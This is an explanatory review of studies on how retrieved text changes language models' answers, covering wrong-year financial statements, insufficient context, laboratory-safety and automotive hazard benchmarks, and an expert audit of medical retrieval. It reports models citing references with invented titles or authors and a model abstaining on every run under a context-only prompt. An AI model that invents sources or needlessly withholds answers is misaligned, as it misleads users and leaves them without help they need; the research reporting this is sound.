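The AI company Seekr tested a similar case with financial statements of the US Treasury, which look much alike from year to year. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports the results for 80 questions. With only the correct statement in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B answered 95.0% correctly and Qwen2.5-72B 92.5%. When Seekr added the statements for other years, accuracy fell to 85.0% for Llama and 87.5% for Qwen. Seekr traced answers back to their sources and found that the models sometimes relied on the wrong statement.

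These drops amount to eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen, so their exact sizes mean little. Accuracy fell much further when a retriever had to find the right statement among all of them, to 37.1% for Llama and 30.4% for Qwen on the questions they answered, mostly because the retriever picked the wrong statement. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones might be better at keeping the years apart, but a better language model would not help much with retrieval errors, since it cannot use a statement that the retriever did not return.

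### Related text without the answer

In most of the tests so far, the prompt contained the answer. But a retriever often misses it, leaving the model with only related text. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), from Google and two universities, studied this case in *Sufficient Context*.

"Sufficient Context: A New Lens on Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems" defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if some answer A′ is plausible given the information in C. A deployed system could use this definition because applying it doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For the same reason, a text that supports a wrong answer can count as sufficient.

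Rashtchian and Juan (2025) illustrate in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* how a text can be relevant but insufficient to answer a question. Their example is the question of which famous laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is very relevant, but it does not name a laboratory.

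The definition also covers ambiguous text. Joren and colleagues give an example in which the question is which country Ali lives in and, according to the text, he lives in Paris. The text is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient with the added detail that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Joren and colleagues tested five models on 115 difficult questions that human annotators had labelled together with their retrieved text. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered incorrectly and the percentage on which it abstained. The model answered the rest correctly.

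| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Abstained, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Abstained, insufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 11.1 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 1.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 4.8 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 3.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

The models usually abstained when the text was insufficient, but three of the five gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rate with sufficient text and one of the highest with insufficient text. Only 52 questions had insufficient text, so each one accounts for about 2 percentage points in the rates for that group.

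Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. On a larger set of questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained 84.1% of the time without retrieved text and 52% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. Gemini's drop is partly a good sign, because its 100% comes from questions whose answers change over time, which a model should decline to answer without current documents. Joren and colleagues suggest that retrieved text may make a model more confident regardless of its content.

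Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no retrieved text and 66.1% incorrectly with insufficient text. This comparison may overstate the effect of the text, because the first figure covers all the questions and the second covers only those for which retrieval had failed, which may be harder. Testing the model on the same questions with and without the insufficient text would isolate the text's effect.

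Insufficient text can still help a model answer correctly. On larger benchmarks, the best models answered between 35% and 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Sometimes the model could answer without the text. In other cases, the text supplied one missing fact and the model supplied the rest. A tool that declined to answer whenever the text was insufficient would lose these correct answers.

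Joren and colleagues therefore combined a sufficiency label with the model's own confidence to decide when to abstain. For Gemini, GPT and Gemma models, this increased the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%. Training a model to abstain worked less well. After they fine-tuned a small Mistral model on examples with the answer "I don't know", its abstention rate on one dataset fell from 11.8% to about 2%.

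### A prompt that allows only the retrieved text

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about famous people and places. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to write "Not enough information". In one condition, the context was three true passages on other topics, and the model abstained in all 147 runs.

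The model was right 83.7% of the time when it was given no passages and told to use its own knowledge. With normally retrieved passages, it was right 77.6% of the time and abstained in 12.2% of runs. For example, when Fasolino asked which team Kaepernick had played for, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers without passages but wrote "Not enough information" with the retrieved ones.

The 147 runs cover only 37 different questions, and the experiment used a single small model. The comparison with the closed-book answers is also inexact, because the closed-book answers required a different instruction. But these limitations are too minor to explain a fall from 83.7% to zero.

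The model followed its instruction, which ruled out using anything it had learned in training, so it would be misleading to call this result distraction. The off-topic passages did not lead it to a single wrong answer. This behaviour may be right for a fact-checking service, but it would be a serious defect in a tool that is supposed to list every hazard it can. A developer could easily introduce that defect by trying to prevent invented facts.

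### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers added different kinds of text. Models can usually identify a random document as irrelevant to the question, but related text contains something that looks like an answer. This would explain why on-topic sentences did more harm than off-topic ones in the study by Shi and colleagues, and why related documents harmed gpt-5-mini's performance more than unrelated documents of similar length. It may also explain why the models that Joren and colleagues tested often gave wrong answers where Fasolino's model always abstained, although the models and prompts also differed.

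It also matters whether the model already knew the answer. Amiraz and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how much knowledge a prompt can suppress. When none of the five passages was relevant, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 39.8% of trivia questions correctly. After they trained it on 800 questions from a different dataset, together with strongly distracting passages, its score on the same kind of trivia question rose to 68.9%. So little training could hardly have taught the model that many new facts, so it must have already known many of the answers and failed to give them.

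Safety work draws on facts a model learned in training and facts it didn't. A model has probably read a great deal about toluene vapour, so the wrong passages could easily make its answer worse. It has probably never seen a manufacturer's internal brake specification, so its answer would be guesswork without retrieval. Fasolino makes a similar point about the famous people and places in his questions, and warns that the results may not carry over to facts outside the training data. Experiments on well-known facts probably make retrieval look less valuable than it is for specialised documents.

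Finally, the prompts differed in whether the model could use what it already knew. A model told to use only the retrieved text abstains when the search fails, while a model given a looser prompt may answer correctly from memory or guess wrong. Accuracy figures can obscure this difference. Luo and colleagues also told their models to use only the documents and counted every refusal as incorrect, so some of the points gpt-5-mini lost may be refusals, which are easier for a user to notice than wrong answers.

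The prompt is the easiest of these three factors to change. A developer could ask for a list of the hazards that the passages support, followed by a separate list of any others from the model's training. A reviewer would see which hazards lack a source, and the model would still list hazards if the search failed. None of these experiments tested such a prompt.

### Finding a fact and using it in a judgement

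Most of these experiments test whether a model can find a fact among other text. A safety analysis also requires judgement, such as deciding how severe a hazard is. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, found that irrelevant text can worsen a model's judgement even when the model can still find the fact.

They worked with the annual reports of twelve US companies. For each company they wrote one paragraph about a specific risk, such as a loan condition that the company was close to breaching. They then asked a model whether to buy or sell, with this paragraph in the report or with neutral text of the same length in its place. The influence of the warning is the difference between the two:

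influence = judgement with the warning − average judgement with neutral text

One experiment kept all the information about the company fixed and added unrelated accounting and legal prose until the prompt grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The average was taken over five different neutral paragraphs.

In the shortest prompt, the warning raised the probability that Qwen3.5-9B would recommend selling by 3.2 percentage points. The increase fell to 0.5 points at 8,000 tokens and 0.1 at 32,000, no more than an irrelevant paragraph would cause. Yet when Liu and Liu asked directly about the risk, the model gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length, so a test that asked only for the facts would not have detected the warning's declining effect on recommendations.

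They also varied the severity of the risk, from almost harmless to nearly ruinous. At 2,000 tokens, the model's probability of recommending a sale differed by 23 percentage points between the mildest and the most severe version. At 128,000 tokens, the difference was only 4 points, although the model still put 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 93% at 2,000 tokens. If the same happened in a HARA, the severity ratings would bunch together.

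Larger models did better. For the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, the warning's influence fell from 10.5 points to 3.4 but remained clearly measurable. The commercial model qwen3.8-max stated the probability that the company would default. The warning raised that probability by 6.1 points in the shortest prompt and 3.2 in the longest, but the decline could be due to chance.

Related text again degraded the output more than unrelated text. When other companies' risk warnings were added to an 8,000-token prompt, a company's own warning lowered qwen3.8-max's risk estimate by 4.3 points, so the model rated a company that disclosed a serious risk as safer than one that did not.

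Letting the model reason for longer did not restore the influence of the warning, and repeating the paragraph word for word near the question helped little. A short, structured restatement of the relevant facts immediately before the question worked much better, raising the influence to 8.5 points at 128,000 tokens. When the report was summarised piece by piece, the warning had no influence at any length because the summaries left it out.

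Like these judgements, a hazard rating depends on a few details in a longer text. A model might correctly report, when asked, that the road in a scenario is wet, and still rate the event as if the road were dry. Liu and Liu tested only financial judgements, so this remains a guess. An easy check would be to rate the same scenario with and without the wet road and see whether the rating changes.

### From short answers to hazard lists

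An instruction to use only the retrieved text would probably cause a less visible failure in a hazard list than in Fasolino's experiment, where missing information led to a refusal. In the hot-plate example, a model with the same instruction could list ignition and vapour exposure but leave out burns, for which it has no passage. It would probably not write "Not enough information", since the other passages are enough for an answer, and the student would receive a list that looks complete.

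The definition of sufficient context has a related gap, since it doesn't require the answer to be complete. A list of two hazards is a plausible answer to the student's question, so a text that supports only those two could count as sufficient. The definition works for a question about which laboratory had a room 404, because a plausible answer to that question is also complete. For hazard lists, the coverage measure of Kim and colleagues is more informative, but someone must first write down the must-have statements.

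The distracting effect is also not easily applied to safety analysis. It depends on the model declining to answer when a passage contains no answer, but almost any safety passage contains something that could go on a list of hazards or precautions. Given the general passage about eye protection and gloves, a model would be unlikely to output "NO-RESPONSE". The score would be high, but it would not show whether the passage had caused the model to omit burns.

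General passages are largely missing from these experiments. Researchers added text that was random, related but without the answer, or nearly identical to the right document. In a test with one correct answer, general advice to wear gloves would be irrelevant, but in a hazard list it can displace a hazard such as burns. To measure this, an experiment would have to add general passages to a fixed set of useful ones and count how many of the required hazards remain in the answer.

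Question-answering tests may also underestimate the value of loosely related text. To make their test fair, Luo and colleagues had to remove every document that might contain the answer. In a real hazard analysis, nobody has the complete answer beforehand, and a passage about a different situation may reveal a hazard that the analyst had not considered. For example, a report on a burst flask might lead the model to list the possibility that someone will put a lid on the container.

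## Benchmark comparisons with and without retrieval on safety tasks

Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing general passages when they added retrieval to LabSafety Bench, the source of the hot-plate scenario. They took the passages from official guidance for laboratories in general, and most of the models they tested did worse with the passages than without them.

### The laboratory tasks and the retrieved text

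LabSafety Bench has 632 text-only multiple-choice questions, 133 that include an image, and 404 written scenarios. The multiple-choice questions follow the rules of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. The scenarios are the basis for 3,128 open-ended questions of two types. In the hazard test, the model lists the dangers in a situation. In the consequence test, it predicts what will happen if someone takes a particular unsafe action.

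Multiple-choice answers are marked right or wrong, but the hazard score depends on how many hazards from a reference list appear in the model's answer, so it measures completeness more than factuality. None of the 19 models that Zhou and colleagues evaluated scored above 70% on the hazard test.

Newer models also do worse on scenarios than on exam questions. *LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that process images as well as text, and their performance dropped by an average of 32.0% from multiple-choice questions to professional laboratory scenarios. A good exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model can assess a real experiment.

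For the retrieval test, Zhou and colleagues built a collection from OSHA and World Health Organization guidance and similar documents. They embedded the passages with bge-m3, an openly available model, and added the top two passages, each up to 500 tokens long, to the prompt.

If one of the two retrieved passages is general advice about gloves, the other would have to support all three reference hazards of the hot-plate scenario to reach full coverage. Guidance written for all laboratories is also unlikely to discuss the combination of ethanol, toluene, open containers and hot plates.

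The set-up favoured retrieval in one respect, because the multiple-choice questions follow OSHA rules and the collection contained OSHA guidance. The searches therefore had a reasonable chance of finding the rule behind a question.

### What happened to the scores

Retrieval noticeably lowered accuracy for most of the models, including strong commercial and open ones. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the paper, notes that one would expect retrieval to improve accuracy on knowledge questions and at least not reduce it on scenarios.

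According to the same commentary, the models were already dated when *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in January 2026. The journal had received the manuscript in May 2025 and accepted it in November. As of December 2026, the models are several generations old, and no one seems to have published a retest of the retrieval result with current models.

The outcome of a retest on newer models is hard to predict. They seem less easily misled by extra text, so general guidance might do less harm, but it would probably also be less useful because they already know more about laboratory safety.

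### General hints for weak and strong models

Zhou and colleagues also ran a related test with no retriever, in which they gave the models general safety hints written without seeing the question. The hints raised the accuracy of Vicuna 13B, a small open model from 2023, by 22.78 percentage points, or 144 of the 632 text questions. They helped stronger models little and made some of them worse.

The hints didn't come from a search, so bad search results can't explain why they failed to help the stronger models. A more likely reason is that the hints repeated information those models had already learned.

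The rule for keeping a passage, p > h / (g + h), sets a much lower threshold for a weak model than for a strong one. Suppose a useless hint lowers either model's score by h = 0.02. If a useful hint raises the weak model's score by g = 0.20, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.22, or about 0.09, so almost any hint is worth trying. If it raises the strong model's score by only 0.01, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.03, or about 0.67. These numbers are invented, but they fit the pattern in the results.

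However, the results with hints aren't enough to explain what happened in the retrieval test. Multiple-choice questions list the correct answer, so a hint only has to help the model recognise it. In the hazard test, the model has to produce the answer itself, so general text can more easily steer it towards some hazards and away from others.

Tools did not clearly improve performance either. Zhou and colleagues got mixed results when they tested ChemCrow, an agent that connects a language model to chemistry tools. Such an agent decides when to look something up, so it can avoid some useless searches. It still has to recognise when it needs information, which may be the harder part of finding a hazard that nobody has mentioned.

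### Whether "contextual distraction" explains the decline

Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to "contextual distraction", in which retrieved text can be entirely correct and still draw the model away from subtle details in the scenario that it would otherwise have used. In the hot-plate example, sound advice on chemical storage might lead the model to write about storage and overlook that the containers are open.

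The explanation is plausible and fits results from two other studies. Tian and colleagues saw losses with only two irrelevant passages, and in Liu and Liu's experiment a model could repeat company warnings but no longer acted on them. But neither study used laboratory scenarios, and Liu and Liu saw the warnings lose their influence in prompts of at least 8,000 tokens, while Zhou and colleagues added at most 1,000. Because they added so little text, prompt length is also an unlikely cause.

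The main difficulty is that Zhou and colleagues compared guidance with no guidance, rather than general passages with specific ones, so their test cannot separate the effect of generality from the effect of adding any text. The retriever may also have returned off-topic passages, as easily happens with queries as long as these scenarios.

Answer length is another possible cause. Zhou and colleagues found that it affects the hazard score, since a model that lists twelve hazards has more chances to match the reference list than one that lists six. If the retrieved passages led the models to write shorter answers, the score could fall even if the models understood the scenario just as well. This explanation can't apply to the multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single option.

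An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same model each scenario under four conditions:

| Text added to the scenario | What the condition would measure |
|---|---|
| None | The closed-book score |
| Two general safety passages | The effect of general guidance |
| Two passages specific to the materials and equipment | The effect of specific guidance |
| Two passages on an unrelated subject, of the same length | The effect of added text as such |

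Every answer would have to list the same number of hazards. If general guidance lowered the score more than unrelated passages did, the case for contextual distraction would be much stronger. If both lowered it equally, the content of the guidance would hardly matter. If specific passages raised the score, the right response to the original result would be to improve the document collection.

A simpler remedy might work whatever the cause. The commentary *Contextual Distraction* proposes, but does not test, having the model answer first, retrieve, and then explicitly reconcile its answer with the retrieved text. Retrieved passages could not keep the model from identifying burns if its first answer already included them. The passages could still lead it to delete burns during the reconciliation, so a cautious version would let the model add hazards but require a stated reason for removing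 one.

### Studies in which retrieval helped

Retrieval has produced better results elsewhere in chemistry. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Chemistry* (2025) reports an average relative improvement of 17.4% over answers without retrieval, across a range of models. An improvement of that size would raise a score of 50 to 58.7.

In the chemistry benchmark, the best document collection depended on the task. Designing molecules and predicting reactions benefited more from scientific literature, while naming compounds and converting between notations benefited more from structured databases. This may partly explain the poor result in the laboratory test, which used the same official guidance for exam questions, hazard lists and predicted consequences. However, combining all the collections often gave the most robust results in the chemistry benchmark, so a narrow collection is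 not always better.

These were chemistry tasks, not safety assessments. A closer comparison is *Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano, Lenarduzzi and Taibi, 2024), which studied risk analysis for mission-critical systems. It used 193 scenarios from more than 50 analyses in a company's archive to compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as base models, with retrieval, and after fine-tuning on the company's examples. Two human experts did the same work, and three others reviewed the results.

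The human experts were the most accurate, and the fine-tuned models were the most accurate of the models. The models with retrieval hallucinated the least and were the best at uncovering hidden risks. But Esposito and colleagues recommend the base models, without retrieval, for comprehensiveness.

Retrieved documents can both introduce risks that the model would have missed and displace risks that it would have listed without them. A study that counted only newly discovered risks would therefore favour retrieval, while one that counted only omissions from a standard list might favour the base model. The hazard score in LabSafety Bench is of the second kind, because it gives no credit for a real hazard that is missing from the reference list.

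Both GPT models in *Beyond Words* are now very old, so the finding about comprehensiveness may not hold for current models, which can write long, detailed answers with or without retrieved documents.

The largest figures in favour of retrieval come from a study of machinery risk classification under ISO 12100 and ISO 13849. It reported 75.8% with retrieval and 24.2% without. Two separate accuracy rates would add up to exactly 100%, as these figures do, only by coincidence, so they may instead be the shares of cases in which each version did better. If so, retrieval did better in about three out of four cases, but the accuracy of either version is unknown.

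### Looking up a rule and judging a scenario

Retrieval might help with machinery classification in particular because of how ISO 13849 sets the reliability required of a machine's safety controls. An engineer determines the required level, on a scale from a to e, by judging whether the possible injury is slight or serious, whether exposure to the danger is rare or frequent, and whether avoiding the harm is possible or scarcely possible. Serious injury, frequent exposure and scarcely possible avoidance give level e, and changing any one of the three lowers the level.

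Once the engineer has made the three choices, the rest is a lookup in the chart. A model that does not remember the chart would have to guess, but one retrieved passage could supply it. However, the chart does not show whether a worker could pull a hand out of a particular press in time, which depends on the press's speed, the worker's position and perhaps the lighting.

This suggests that retrieval should help a model look up a rule but not judge a scenario, which the evidence only partly supports. Structured databases helped models name compounds, which is mostly lookup. But the chemistry benchmark also showed gains in predicting reactions, which requires judgement, and the retrieved documents in *Beyond Words* helped uncover hidden risks in scenarios. The strong models in the hint test also gained little on multiple-choice questions, many of which presumably depend on a rule.

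A better dividing line might be whether the retrieved text supplies something that the task needs and the model lacks. Rules from an obscure standard and a company's record of earlier accidents qualify, but advice to wear gloves doesn't for any recent model. The distinction between rules and judgement is still a useful rough guide, because published rules are easy to put in a document collection, while the details of a new scenario have to come from the query.

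### What decides a rating in an automotive analysis

An automotive hazard analysis (HARA) cleanly separates judgement from rule-following, since engineers judge severity, exposure and controllability and then look up the ASIL in a table. Wu and colleagues assembled 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects for their SAFARI benchmark.

All 3,000 cases involve the same malfunction: a car produces drive force that the driver did not ask for. Only the circumstances vary, such as the road, the weather, the speeds and the distance to other road users, so a model has to use these details because recognising the malfunction doesn't help. Certified engineers wrote the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer resolved the rest.

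The nine models, all from 2026, were very good at the parts that hardly depend on details. A language model graded the written answers from 1 to 5, and Wu and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. Most results for naming the people at risk were above 0.9. The best result for describing how the malfunction leads to an accident in the given scenario was 0.200, or about 1.8 out of 5.

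Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as generally good at generating hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with that score. The score may be too harsh, because the slope in the downhill-road example was unstated, but the model also left out the distance, which it had.

A rough calculation shows why distance matters. At 40 km/h, a car covers 11.1 metres per second. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops after about 20 metres. An attentive driver can therefore probably avoid a pedestrian 33 metres ahead, but not one 10 metres ahead. Unwanted drive force would lengthen the stopping distance, but the distance to the pedestrian would still matter. The description "The car accelerates towards a pedestrian" fits both cases, so it doesn't help to rate either one.

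Wu and colleagues compared the models with a simple program that rates each case by fixed rules. For controllability, it assigns C2 if there is no driver or the other road user is within a predefined safe distance, and C0 otherwise. They measured performance with macro-F1, which scores each class on how many of its cases a model finds and how often the model is right when it chooses that class, then averages the scores equally across classes. They tested nine models with two styles of prompt, which gave 18 sets of results.

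| Rating | Rule-based program (macro-F1) | Best model result (macro-F1) | Model results that the program beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

A two-condition rule beat most of the model results on controllability, even though it is a poor rule that never assigns C1 or C3. It did better than most because it always uses the distance and the presence of a driver. All five model results that beat the rule came from prompts that did not ask for written reasoning.

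Macro-F1 is a better guide than accuracy here because QM, the lowest level, is so common. If 70 of 100 cases were QM and 10 each were A, B and C, a program that always answered QM would be 70% accurate, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.21 and it would miss every case that needs special safety measures. Accuracy may have risen for a similar reason when the prompt asked for written reasoning. Qwen3.5-122B's accuracy on the ASIL rose from 23.7% to 53.3%, but across all nine models, the share of cases at level C, the highest in the benchmark, that were wrongly assigned to QM rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

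SAFARI does not test whether retrieval helps, because every prompt included three worked examples retrieved from 1,600 training cases. The models scored low even with these examples, and might have scored even lower without them. Unlike the guidance in the laboratory test, each example was a complete case with the engineers' ratings.

Such examples could help a great deal, because they show how engineers apply the rating scales. They could also mislead in a way that general guidance can't, because every case in the collection involves the same malfunction and a retrieved example may match the new case in everything except the distance. If the example has a pedestrian at 10 metres and the new case has one at 33, a model that copies the example's controllability rating will be wrong, even though the passage is accurate, specific and almost exactly on topic. Running the same cases with no examples,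 and then with examples that differ in one decisive detail, would measure both effects.

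## An expert audit of retrieval in medicine

LabSafety Bench scores only the final answers, so its results cannot show why retrieval lowered the scores. In medicine, Kim and colleagues had 18 annotators check every stage by hand. The annotators made 80,502 judgements about the passages a retriever found, the passages two models cited, and the answers the models wrote with and without retrieval.

### The queries and the annotators

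Half of the 200 queries were questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service. The other half were practice cases for the US medical licensing examination, which describe a patient's history, symptoms and test results before asking a question. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered each query twice, once with the top 16 passages and once without any, for a total of 800 answers.

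Kim and colleagues wanted a typical system, so they reviewed 29 medical RAG papers and chose the most common retriever, MedCPT, a model trained on searches of the PubMed literature database. Their broad document collection combined 23.9 million PubMed articles with Wikipedia, medical textbooks, clinical guidelines and a reference work called StatPearls.

Nine medical students and recent graduates judged the passages and citations. Nine residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) judged the answers. They worked from 1,925 must-have statements, or nearly ten per query.

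### What the retriever found

Only about 22% of the passages were relevant. The results were worse for the exam cases than for the patients' questions:

| Measure, for the top 16 passages | Patient questions (%) | Exam cases (%) | All queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28.1 | 15.3 | 21.7 |
| Queries with no relevant passage | 25 | 37 | 31 |
| Must-have statements with support (coverage) | 40.0 | 25.6 | 32.8 |

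Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of detail in the exam cases. As with the hot-plate query, a passage can match many details, such as the patient's age and blood pressure, without covering the one or two findings that decide the diagnosis. Retrieval for a driving scenario in a HARA could easily have the same problem.

However, part of the gap may come from how the must-have statements were selected. People selected them for the patients' questions, while GPT-4o selected them from published explanations for the exam cases.

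A passage had to do more than share a topic with the query to count as relevant. In one example from the annotators' training, a passage on how digoxin affects electrical signals in the heart did not support a statement about how calcium channel blockers affect them. But passages that supported only part of a statement also counted, so an overly strict standard probably doesn't explain the low precision.

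### Which passages the models cited

On average, GPT-4o cited 1.8 relevant and 2.6 irrelevant passages per answer, and Llama cited 1.2 relevant and 1.6 irrelevant, so 41% of GPT-4o's cited passages and 43% of Llama's were relevant. Random choice would have given about 22%, so the models had some ability to pick out relevant passages. However, GPT-4o cited only 49% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama cited only 28%.

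The models also added references that were not among the passages. These made up 10% of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's. Kim and colleagues searched for the added references online and could not find 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's. Many of those they could not find had invented titles or authors.

Citations are only a rough guide to what influenced an answer. A model can use a passage without citing it, or cite a passage for information it had already learned in training.

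### What happened to the answers

Both models did slightly worse with retrieval on every measure of answer quality. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 | −1.0 |
| Statements that were correct | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers with every must-have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must-have statements included | −0.4 | −5.4 |

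Without retrieval, 68.0% of GPT-4o's answers and 39.5% of Llama's contained no false statements. Answers averaged about 20 statements, so a small increase in false statements could noticeably lower these percentages.

Some of these changes could be due to chance. With 200 queries, 2.5 points is five answers and 6 points is twelve. If retrieval had spoiled 30 of GPT-4o's answers and repaired 18, for example, the difference of twelve would not be statistically significant. Kim and colleagues also generated the answers with some randomness, so a second run would have given somewhat different results. The audit is therefore stronger evidence that this typical system failed to improve the answers than that it made them worse.

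Kim and colleagues then grouped the statements by the evidence the models had cited for them. GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. Llama's figures were 93.8% and 85.5%, so its error rate more than doubled, from 6.2% to 14.5%. The irrelevant passages may not have caused all of these errors, because a model might cite such passages more often on difficult queries, where it would make more mistakes anyway.

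The equivalent analysis of completeness uses the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. The table gives the percentage of these statements that each model included in its answers.

| Support for the must-have statement | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| In a passage that the model cited | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
| In a passage that the model did not cite | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
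| In none of the 16 passages | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

About two-thirds of the must-have statements belong in the bottom row. Llama included 51.3% of these when it answered from its training alone, but only 44.8% when it had 16 passages that did not mention them. Retrieval seems to have made it leave out facts it would otherwise have included. This is the same displacement as in the hot-plate example, measured here in a safety-critical field. GPT-4o's drop was much smaller, at 2.1 percentage points.

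The top row probably exaggerates the benefit of good passages. A model is more likely to cite a passage for a fact it mentions than for one it omits, so successes tend to end up in the top row and failures in the middle one.

### How passages led to errors

Kim and colleagues also read through cases in which retrieval had made the answer less accurate. In one, GPT-4o without retrieval correctly classified a patient's level of the hormone prolactin (28 ng/mL) as normal. With retrieval, it classified the level as abnormal, apparently because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not apply to the question.

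Another patient asked for the safest amount of the painkiller Advil to take at one time. GPT-4o answered 400 mg, probably because several retrieved studies had used that as a standard dose, although they had not investigated which dose was safest.

Sometimes the retrieved passages led the models to answer a different question. Without retrieval, both models answered "How long does this year's flu usually last?" by describing how long a person stays ill, but with retrieval they wrote about the length of the flu season. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the retriever returned text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant. A collection without Wikipedia might have prevented that error, but probably not the one about flu.

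### A trial of two remedies

The audit suggested two changes: removing irrelevant passages before the model reads them, and searching with a better query. Kim and colleagues tested both.

Their relevance filter was another copy of Llama-3.1-8B, which takes the query and one passage and outputs "Yes" or "No". They fine-tuned it on the 3,200 passages the annotators had labelled. In cross-validation, on passages it had not been trained on, 59% of the passages the filter kept were relevant, and it kept 66% of all the relevant ones.

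For an average query in the audit, the filter would reduce 16 passages to about four, removing about 11 of the 12.5 irrelevant passages but also 1.2 of the 3.5 relevant ones. Without this training, GPT-4o filtered more strictly. Of the passages it kept, 70% were relevant, but it discarded two-thirds of the relevant ones.

In the second remedy, the model first answers the question without retrieval, explaining its reasoning step by step. The retriever then searches with this answer instead of the original question. The method follows *Rationale-Guided Retrieval Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (Sohn et al., 2025). A reasoned answer leaves out many incidental details of a long case and adds medical terms that a short question lacks. But a wrong first answer may lead the search towards passages that seem to support it.

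On exam questions from the MedQA set, the filter classified 32% of passages as relevant after this rewriting, compared with 13% for the original questions. This is a large improvement, but it was measured by the filter, which makes many mistakes, and not by the annotators.

Kim and colleagues tested the remedies on five sets of multiple-choice questions, using up to 500 questions from each set and 1 to 32 passages per question. The table shows Llama's percentage of correct answers with 32 passages.

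| Question set | No retrieval | Standard RAG | Filter only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2 | 63.6 | 70.2 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 73.8 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (medical subjects) | 62.0 | 64.2 | 60.2 | 61.8 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA | 52.8 | 62.0 | 63.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.6 | 21.8 |

The two remedies together gave the best result on four of the five sets. Kim and colleagues report gains over no retrieval of up to 12.0 points on MedMCQA and 8.2 on MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA, standard RAG accounted for 9.2 of the 12.0 points, and the remedies added the other 2.8, or about 14 questions. On MedQA, standard RAG did worse than no retrieval, but RAG with the remedies did better. The paper's supplement gives slightly different figures for MedXpertQA, with 20.6% for the combination.

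Each headline gain is also the best of six results, one for each number of passages. Choosing the best result after seeing the scores tends to overstate the gain on new questions.

Filtering alone sometimes did worse than standard RAG. It lowered Llama's score on MMLU-Pro from 64.2% to 60.2% and, with a single passage, GPT-4o's score on MedMCQA from 78.2% to 74.2%. Differences this small could be due to chance, but a filter that discards a third of the relevant passages could plausibly lower scores.

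GPT-4o gained less overall. Without retrieval, it already answered 92.2% of MedQA, 93.0% of MMLU and 86.4% of MMLU-Pro correctly. Standard RAG lowered all three scores at every number of passages tested, and the combination of remedies did not raise any of them above these baselines. On the two harder sets, the combination raised scores above those without retrieval by up to 3.4 points (MedMCQA) and 6.6 points (MedXpertQA). Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use a small set of test questions to decide whether a strong model needs retrieval.

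The audit measured omissions, but the trial counted only correct multiple-choice answers, so it cannot show whether either remedy stops a model from leaving out facts. This is a large gap for safety analysis. A filter could even make an omission more likely if it removed the only passage that mentioned a hazard.

### Limits of the audit

The annotators agreed well on which passages were relevant and which ones the models had cited, but less well on whether statements were correct. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.757 for relevance, 0.926 for citations, 0.742 for completeness and 0.512 for factuality. The same person judged all four answers to a query, so a strict annotator would have lowered the scores both with and without retrieval. Even so, a factuality difference of one or two points between answers is small given how often the doctors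 disagreed about factuality.

The audit also used only one retriever, MedCPT. In the trial of remedies, Kim and colleagues tested two more with Llama, the word-based BM25 and a newer embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Neither was consistently better than MedCPT, so a different retriever would probably not have solved the problem. However, the best combination of remedies varied. With these two retrievers, rewriting alone beat rewriting plus filtering in 8 of 20 comparisons.

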